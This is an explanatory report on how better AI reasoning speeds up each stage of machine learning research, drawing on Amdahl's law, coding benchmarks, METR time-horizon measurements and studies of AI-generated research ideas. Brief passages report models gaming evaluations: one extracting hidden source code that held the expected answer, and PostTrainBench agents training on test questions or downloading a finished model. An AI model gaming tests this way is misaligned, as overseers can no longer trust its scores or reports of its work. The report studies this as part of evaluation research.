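# Which stages of machine learning research speed up when AI reasons better

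## The stages of machine learning research and what it means for one to depend on reasoning

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers look for ways to make programs learn better, through new model designs, training methods, data and uses of computing power. Most of this research is experimental. Someone has an idea, writes the code for it, trains one model with the change and one without, and compares the two. In the past few years, researchers have handed more and more of this work to AI models, as the models' reasoning has improved a great deal. How much this speeds up research depends on how much time each stage took before.

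Machine learning research has four stages. Ideation means choosing problems and proposing methods. Coding turns a proposal into a working program. Experiment execution is the time chips spend training or testing a model. Analysis means interpreting the results.

### One project from start to finish

Owen (2024) presented eight researchers with a small project of this kind in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. The project was to replace an existing language model's attention mechanism with a sparse one, train the altered model a little further, and measure its performance. Attention is the part of the model that relates each word of a text to the others. The computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, and a sparse version reduces this by computing only some of the pairs.

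In ideation, the researcher reads earlier work, picks a few sparse patterns worth trying and decides what would count as success, such as the same test score with half the computation. The researcher also plans which versions to compare and how many times. This stage uses almost no computation, but a badly chosen question wastes all the work that follows. According to *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full report on the interviews, six of the eight interviewees stressed the stage's importance, though by their accounts it takes little time of its own.

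Coding takes longer. The researcher rewrites the attention routine, checks that the model's existing weights (the numbers it learned in training) still work with it, and looks for bugs, running tests of a few seconds or minutes throughout. Researchers disagree about how long this takes. One interviewee had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, while another estimated that this sort of task takes hours or days within a project of several months.

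The next stage is running the experiments. Suppose the plan has three sparse patterns plus the original, each trained three times because results vary slightly between runs. That makes twelve runs, which take four days at eight hours each on a single machine. The researcher submits the jobs, checks the curves occasionally, and otherwise waits or does something else. Running experiments on large clusters takes more work. One of Owen's interviewees kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand, whereas people with small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a task.

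Analysis begins when the scores arrive. Suppose one pattern scores slightly worse than the original. The cause could be the idea, chance variation or an unnoticed bug, and the researcher has to work out which by comparing repeated runs and reading examples of the model's output. This often sends the project back to an earlier stage. A strange result needs its own small hypothesis and experiment, so the researcher repeats the stages on a smaller scale within the main experiment.

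In a big lab, part of what a researcher waits for is a turn on the chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, sketches a typical month in which one big training run takes most of the chips and several teams share the rest. Each team has about one small-scale run a week, plus even smaller warm-up runs to catch bugs. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments, so they are rarely idle.

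Other authors draw the boundaries elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into two activities, selecting experiments and implementing them, and count both coding and running as implementation. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation across the sciences, has five stages, with separate ones for reading the literature and for writing up. It also grades systems separately by who does the work and who checks it, because a person may still spend a day checking a stage that AI carries out. The boundary between coding and runs is the important one for reasoning, because better reasoning can shorten the time it takes to write a program but not the time a chip takes to finish a fixed number of training steps.

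### Reasoning models, agents and three uses of compute

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This training is usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem.

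An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by editing files and launching training runs. A chatbot can propose a sparse pattern or a few lines of code, but someone then has to copy, run and repair them. An agent can do all of these steps itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, first copied snippets out of a chat window, then used agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. An agent could submit the twelve runs of the sparse-attention project and monitor them overnight, but each run would still take eight hours.

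Labs use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used for the final training run of a model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs like those twelve. Inference compute is used to run finished models, which in research mostly means running agents. All three draw on the same supply of chips. Three of Owen's interviewees raised this as a practical obstacle to automation, because if agents need a lot of compute, a lab might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models.

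### Two channels

The sensitivity of a stage is how much it speeds up or improves when the model's reasoning gets better and the other inputs (people, chips and data) stay fixed. The same definition applies to research as a whole. Better reasoning can have this effect in two ways.

Better reasoning can speed up a stage directly by reducing the time its work takes. For example, coding takes less time when a model finds a bug in one pass instead of five. Ideation and analysis can gain in the same way. Better reasoning has almost no direct effect on the speed of experiment execution, apart from the small amount of human work in submitting and monitoring jobs.

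Better reasoning at one stage can also speed up another indirectly. Someone who thinks hard about the three sparse patterns may work out on paper that one of them cannot carry information across a long document. Dropping that pattern cuts the number of runs from twelve to nine. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting project, bases its model on a similar distinction between automated coding, which helps a project implement experiments faster, and better research taste, which gets more value out of each experiment. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, so it matters in both ideation and analysis.

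Kokotajlo and Lifland list several ways to save compute: checking every experiment for bugs before launch, watching it live and stopping it once the answer is clear, and running a smaller version where that will do. They point out that even medium-sized experiments at leading labs commonly run overnight with nobody watching, which suggests that some compute is wasted. A model that can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this saving as a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is two.

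Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the limit on how far better reasoning can reduce the need for experiments is probably far off, since researchers could also turn to methods that need fewer large runs. It is responding to the objection that machine learning is empirical, so researchers must run experiments to know what works, and once those are as lean as they can be, more thinking doesn't help. But small runs don't always predict the results of large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with researchers, notes that some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so a team that tested one only at small scale would discard it.

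Better reasoning can also indirectly slow a stage down. When code takes less effort to write, more experiments seem worth trying, and the queue for chips grows.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as that part took up time. In computing this goes by the name of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a stage takes a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times faster, its new duration is f/s. Add up the new durations of all stages, and the overall speed-up is one divided by the sum:

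overall speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + f₄/s₄)

The numbers below are illustrative. They describe an imaginary project of 100 hours and come from no study.

| Hours | Original | Coding 10x faster | Ideation, coding and analysis instant | Coding 10x faster, half as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coding | 35 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
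| Analysis | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 68.5 | 40 | 48.5 |
| Overall speed-up | 1x | 1.46x | 2.5x | 2.06x |

Making coding ten times as fast makes the whole project less than 1.5 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.54 times as fast. If the three stages other than the runs took no time at all, the project would be 2.5 times as fast, because the runs would still take 40 hours.

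As the last column shows, the indirect channel, needing fewer runs, has a larger effect once the direct channel has sped up coding. Halving the runs with coding unchanged would give a speed-up of 1.25x. After the coding gain, runs make up 58% of the remaining time, so halving them raises the speed-up from 1.46x to 2.06x. It also raises the maximum speed-up to fivefold, since the project would still take 20 hours if thinking were instant.

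Organisations also run into bottlenecks that a four-row table leaves out. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became a new bottleneck as agents produced more of it.

The arithmetic assumes that the stages follow one another and that the project stays the same, and neither is strictly true. A lab runs many projects at once and can shift chips between them, and a better-chosen project may be worth several ordinary ones even if it takes just as long. The second assumption is at issue in a dispute over *AI 2027*. Defenders of that forecast argued that much better choices of experiment could more than double the pace of progress even if implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes this argument and objects that research consists of many different activities, from cleaning data to designing evaluations, and that a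 gain in one does not simply multiply the rest. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* later conceded that the essay had misread parts of the forecast, particularly what a "superhuman AI researcher" would be able to do. The defenders seem right in principle, since progress can come from better choices as well as from saved time, but the size of that gain in practice is an empirical question. Economists model such trade-offs with production functions, which relate output to a mix of inputs.

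### Separating reasoning from everything else

Most studies of AI in research compare one generation of models with the next. Anthropic, for instance, asks each new model to make the same piece of training code run as fast as possible while still passing its checks. Keeping the exercise fixed makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show why the newer model did better. A new generation reasons better, but it also usually has more recent knowledge, more practice with tools and different training, and it often works inside better surrounding software. Any of these could account for a higher score, so a study that credits the whole gain to reasoning will overstate sensitivity to reasoning.

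One simple way to get a cleaner comparison is to run a single model at several effort settings, which keeps its knowledge and training the same. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum effort. They added a variant that keeps the model working between experiments until it has produced at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the current experiment has finished. This approach varies the amount of reasoning rather than its quality, but it is a close substitute for testing better reasoning.

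A second option is to compare reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model. Both versions have the same initial training on text, so they share most of their knowledge. But the reasoning version's additional training tends to include a lot of coding practice, which may explain part of any gain in coding.

It also helps to hold the coding agent fixed. In *TasteVal*, the model under test acts as a Researcher that describes experiments in words and interprets the reports that come back. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs all the code, and is always the same model. Human experts took the same test through the same Coder, which had no information about whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 120 hours of wall-clock time. The Researcher's tokens do not count against the chip budget, so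 the test separates experimental compute from inference compute. This design separates judgement from coding skill, but by itself it does not separate reasoning from knowledge, since a newer Researcher's training data may cover more methods. Changing the Researcher's effort setting while the Coder stays fixed, as Jaffe and Sherburn also did, comes closest to isolating what reasoning contributes to research taste.

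Few studies are built this way, and the rest of the evidence also has gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data consists mainly of benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), which may not reflect how labs really use AI. It calls for companies to track measures such as how researchers divide their time, which had to be invented for the example above. More data may not settle every disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that specialists start from different assumptions about how research works and can read the same figures in opposite ways.

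| Kind of evidence | Stages it can speak to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of coding and optimisation | Coding, and some analysis | Whether gains carry over to vaguer, longer projects |
| Tests of research ideas | Ideation | Whether ideas that look good also work |
| Tests of choosing and interpreting experiments | Ideation and analysis, and the number of runs needed | Skill at picking the problem in the first place |
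| Whole projects run by agents | All four together | Which stage caused a success or a failure |
| Surveys and controlled trials | Stages that use people's time, above all coding | The effect on research as a whole |
| Records of compute and data | Experiment execution | How far better reasoning could reduce the need |
| Economic models | Research as a whole | Whether the assumed values are right |
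| Measurements of whole labs | Research as a whole | How much is due to AI and how much to more chips or staff |

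## Benchmarks of coding and optimisation

Benchmarks are the most common kind of evidence on AI in research, and most of them test coding. They make it easy to compare models. Their tasks resemble real machine learning work, but designers choose tasks with a clear score, which researchers' own problems often lack.

### How the main benchmarks work

Wijk and colleagues (2024) built *RE-Bench* at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to compare agents directly with human experts. It contains seven problems in research engineering. In one, the agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. In another, it has to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. A starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. In most problems the agent can check its score as often as it likes.

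OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent reads the task description, trains its own models and submits predictions. A program then compares the result with the original leaderboard to determine whether it would have won a medal. This provides a human baseline without testing new participants, though the original competitors often had months and could read one another's public code.

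OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped to write rubrics that break each replication into many small requirements, and a language model judges whether each one is met. Each requirement concerns either the code, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper.

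In *PostTrainBench*, Rank and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, which has only learned to predict text, and asked them to train it further for a particular test, such as maths problems or the use of software tools. The agents had ten hours and one chip to find data, choose a training method and write the code. Rank and colleagues compared the results with the tuned versions released by the models' developers, who had far more time and computing power.

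| Benchmark | Agent's budget | Human comparison | Best agent at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Varied, from 2 to 32 hours in total | 71 attempts of eight hours by 61 experts | 4x the experts' score at 2 hours, half of it at 32 |
| MLE-bench | 24 hours, one A10 chip | Kaggle leaderboards | A medal in 16.9% of competitions |
| PaperBench | 12 hours, one A10 chip | PhD-level researchers, 41.4% after 48 hours on three papers | 21.0% on all papers |
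| PostTrainBench | 10 hours, one H100 chip | Developers' tuned versions, 51.1% | 23.2% |

Benchmark scores reported at launch go out of date quickly. MLE-bench's launch score was 17%, but by January 2026 an agent system called ML-Master 2.0 was winning medals in 56% of its competitions within the same 24-hour limit. Some of that gain came from the software around the model, which stores lessons from earlier experiments and feeds them back in, so the rise does not measure better reasoning alone.

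### Agents start fast and then stall

The best AI agents on RE-Bench scored four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high.

PaperBench showed much the same pattern. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was ahead of the human researchers at first because it writes code quickly. But its score barely moved after the first hour, and the researchers passed it after about a day. Most of its points were for writing code. It earned few for running the code or matching the papers' results, which requires doing experiments and working out why the numbers differ from the papers'.

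Extra time and hardware did little for GPT-4o, a weak model, on MLE-bench. When OpenAI gave it 100 hours per competition instead of 24, its medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8%. Removing its GPU or adding a second one also made little difference. More compute probably didn't help much because the model ran out of useful things to try.

### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, puts many tasks on one scale by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success.

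To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

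A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions, so the horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would be faster.

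From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth has since sped up. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

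Horizons this long are hard to measure. Until the update, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. Adding fifty 32-hour tasks, with two human attempts at each, would take 3,200 hours of expert time, and some attempts would fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

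Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

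It is also unclear whose time to count once a task takes weeks. A large project would take one person a very long time, but a team can split it up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discusses a proposal to use the calendar time of a large team instead, since agents can also divide work among themselves. In MirrorCode, a benchmark on which METR reported early results in April 2026, agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase.

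When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon was hard to interpret because it depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

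### Huge speed-ups and hard bugs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company tested the model. In one test, the model made code that trains a small language model run 34 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another, the model optimised a kernel, and its best version ran 427 times as fast as the starting code. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved the 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). With the standard scaffold, the speed-up was less than half as large.

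Such multipliers depend heavily on how slow the starting code is. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) give the example of the AlgoTune benchmark, where an agent achieved one of the largest speed-ups, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard numerical library. Any competent programmer would know to do this, and a lab's training code contains few such opportunities.

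Models have done much worse at finding out why something went wrong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, covers 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, including odd training curves, unexplained losses of performance and subtle bugs. The model has to diagnose the cause from the code and the records of the runs. GPT-5 solved 2% of the problems, and OpenAI's next few models stayed below 10%. In the same document, GPT-5 completed about 45% of a set of coding changes that OpenAI's own staff had made, which came with a description of what to build and hidden tests to check it. The debugging problems are much closer to analysis than to coding, because the model has to think of possible causes itself and has no score to show whether it is making progress.

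### Agents against people, dollar for dollar

A human baseline of 8 or 40 hours gives only one point on the curve of progress against time. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing the whole curves for agents and human experts, with money on the horizontal axis. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a human expert would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is better value only for budgets below that horizon.

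METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. The code is therefore already close to the best that skilled people can do, unlike the starting code in most benchmarks.

The human figures in this comparison are rough estimates. Two prolific contributors estimated that they spent about 140 hours in total on six records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record, then raised the model's estimates to match the contributors' figures. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

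To test the agents, METR started six models from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds, with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 per run for the model's tokens and the chips. METR then remeasured the agents' solutions, because training times vary a little between runs and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1%, which gave expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively.

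These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human work, the horizons fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it takes $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The improvements of 1% to 1.5% are small and do not depend on that assumption.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, so an agent that used its full $10,000 could spend $7,000 to $9,000 on chips. The two human contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. They tested ideas on one chip where they could, and spent most of their time on ideas that failed. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them told METR. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to many chips. Still, a better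 reasoner should need fewer experiments, which would speed up research indirectly.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and thought about 70% of the ideas could go into the shared code. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which GPT-5.5 had found by timing each step. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He also rejected several tricks that were fitted too closely to the speedrun's exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model being trained reached the target score.

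### Why an agent's returns level off

Even if $3,000 spent on an agent buys as much progress as $3,000 spent on a person, running the agent twice doesn't buy twice as much. Cunningham and Shetty explain why with a model in which people and robots pick apples, where each apple is a possible improvement. A person can reach every apple on the tree, while the robot is cheaper and faster but reaches only the lowest ones.

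Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let x_H and x_A be the spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples that are still on the tree. Then

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term counts the easy improvements, which both the agent and people find, and the second counts the hard ones, which only people find. Spending more on the agent does not change the second term. The agent's curve drops fast and then flattens out.

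For illustration, suppose that the agent can reach 20% of the apples (λ = 0.2). For every thousand dollars, let r_A be 0.5 and r_H be 0.01, so the agent finds low apples 50 times as fast as a person does. Working alone, each would pick the following share of the tree:

| Spending | Agent alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 18.4% | 4.9% |
| $10,000 | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| $22,300 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
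| $50,000 | 20.0% | 39.3% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $22,300. A second agent run of the same size would find almost no further improvements, because the first has already found the easy ones. The human would find another 16% of all the available improvements with a second $22,300.

The best plan is to pay for the agent first and to switch to people when another dollar buys the same from either. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the switching point:

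x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H) ]

With the numbers above, this is about $5,000, well below the expenditure horizon. By the time the agent and the human have made equal total progress, additional spending on the agent has long been poor value.

Cunningham and Shetty infer that each new generation of models produces a one-time jump in progress, after which people carry on at their old rate. Better reasoning raises λ, so the size of the jump depends on how many improvements lie just above the previous generation's reach. In other economic models of AI research, AI multiplies the output of human researchers, so the pace stays higher. The apple-picking model leaves out this help to people, as well as the cost of experiments. It also assumes that human discoveries never bring new apples within the agent's reach, though in practice some seem to. Muon, a method for updating a model's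 weights that people devised for the speedrun, cut training time by 21%, and any such method comes with settings that an agent can tune.

The evidence only partly fits the model. RE-Bench and PaperBench show a fast start followed by a plateau, as do the two oldest models in METR's NanoGPT test. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with a roughly equal gain from each doubling of the budget. Their returns still diminished, but did not plateau within the range METR tested.

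### More thinking from the same model

Most of these comparisons change the model along with its reasoning. MLE-bench offers a slightly better comparison, because OpenAI ran GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview in the same agent software. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions and o1-preview in 16.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

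A more direct way is to stop a model from reasoning in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for Astra, whose horizon METR puts at about a working week. CoT, or chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Without it, Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would make a 40-hour week 60 to 160 times as long. However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the lower one is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks in its set without written reasoning. A model that must answer at once also cannot try something, look at the result and correct itself. The ratio therefore reflects both reasoning and the chance to act on feedback, but it is large enough that reasoning must account for a good part of it.

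Extra tokens help a model less if it already reasons. On METR's tasks, an agent's time horizon rises with spending and then flattens, while human performance keeps improving. Larger budgets do not explain the growth from one model generation to the next, because the horizon still doubles about every three months when spending per task is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. Giving an old model a larger budget is a poor substitute for using a new one.

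### From a score to faster research

If a new model doubles its score on one of these benchmarks, whether research speeds up depends first on how much of the work the task represents. Amdahl's law also applies within a single program. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, made an important kernel for training the Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%.

Passing a test is also easier than producing work that people want to use. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. For its November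 update, METR also included some work of this kind and asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside the labs also show that horizons measured on tidy tasks can be badly misleading as forecasts for untidy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the METR figures are extrapolations rather than measurements and the labs' tasks are messier by nature.

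Agents benefit from quick feedback, which much research does not provide. A run of the NanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of changes in a few days. Finding out whether a change to pre-training (the initial training on text) helps a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do better at improving prompts and agent software, where tests are cheap, than at pre-training. Some improvements found in small runs do carry over to large models. Muon began on the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it. Agents' tuning of settings is less likely to carry over, since the best value of a setting often changes with the size of the model.

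Some scores are also too high because the model has seen the answers. Kaggle competitors publish their solutions on the web, which language models train on. METR started the main runs in its NanoGPT study from a recent record because models that started from a much older one showed signs of already knowing later improvements.

Better reasoning may make scores harder to trust, because a model that is good at finding ways to raise a score is also good at finding illegitimate ones. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. A benchmark's designers can patch each trick once they have seen it. The equivalent in research is a result that only looks like an improvement, and a person has to spend time discovering the error.

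Other features of these tests make AI look less useful than it is. In the tests, agents usually work alone, while most researchers use them as assistants and can discard a bad idea after a minute. METR's NanoGPT agents also spent much of their budget on experiments that a person would have skipped. A researcher who chose the ideas and left the coding to an agent might get more from the same $10,000 than either would alone, but METR has not yet tested this.

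## Tests of research ideas

The agents in these benchmarks start with a problem and a way to measure success. In ideation, researchers have to find the problem themselves, and they may wait months to learn whether it was a good one. Studies of ideation test three abilities that a model can have independently of one another: producing ideas, telling good ideas from bad ones, and producing ideas that work when someone tries them.

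### Reviewers liked AI ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of AI and human ideas. It involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research that deals with text. Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea for a new way of prompting language models, a kind of project that needs little computation. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predates the first reasoning models. The agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. One of the study's authors also picked a separate set of the agent's ideas by hand. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews.

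The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The AI ideas that a person had picked scored 5.34 overall, so the agent had produced better ideas than the ones it chose.

The human ideas were probably not the participants' best. Most participants thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how novel and exciting they found an idea, and hardly at all with how feasible they found it.

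Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct, so generating more ideas soon stopped helping.

### Carrying the ideas out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

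| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas lost their lead and finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

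Changes made during execution explain little of the drop. Participants made about three changes per idea, all to details such as the choice of dataset. Six of the AI ideas called for human raters, and participants used automatic scoring instead to save money, but excluding those six projects did not alter the result. A more important reason is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. Once a project was finished, reviewers could see whether it beat a simple alternative, how much computation it used and which comparisons were missing. Scores before execution were a poor guide to scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers had found most exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting than the rest after execution.

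The drop matters for the speed of research because every idea that looks good and fails uses up coding time and experimental compute.

### What has changed since

Trying an idea now takes much less effort. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes ideas, writes the code and runs hundreds of them in parallel. The model then uses the results to propose another batch. When the task was to train a small model to solve maths problems, ten rounds raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the system cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

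Models can therefore find ideas that work if they can see results, at least where people have not already found most of the improvements. Much of the gain on the maths task came from simplifying the training method and tuning its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stalled.

The surrounding software also affects how good a model's ideas look. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated ideas. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked seventh by itself and second inside an agent system called AI-Researcher. It did worse inside each of the other four agent systems than alone. These comparisons are opinions about proposals, so they have the same weakness as the reviews in the 2024 study.

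Reasoning may make ideas more varied. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared hypotheses from 26 models with those in scientists' papers. Hypotheses from reasoning models were about as varied as the scientists' hypotheses, while models without reasoning tended to propose similar ones. But the papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and the two groups of models differed in more than reasoning.

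In AI research, models still choose ideas differently from people. According to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at a field's frontier in the following year, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with the papers people published in 2026. A judge model looked for matches in five parts of each idea, including the problem, the approach and the research plan.

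The human papers also overlap only partly with one another, so Zhong and colleagues used that overlap as the human level. The AI proposals matched human papers at 18% of that level, and far more often on the problem and motivation than on the approach and plan. Models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than newer models did, so there is no sign that the gap is closing.

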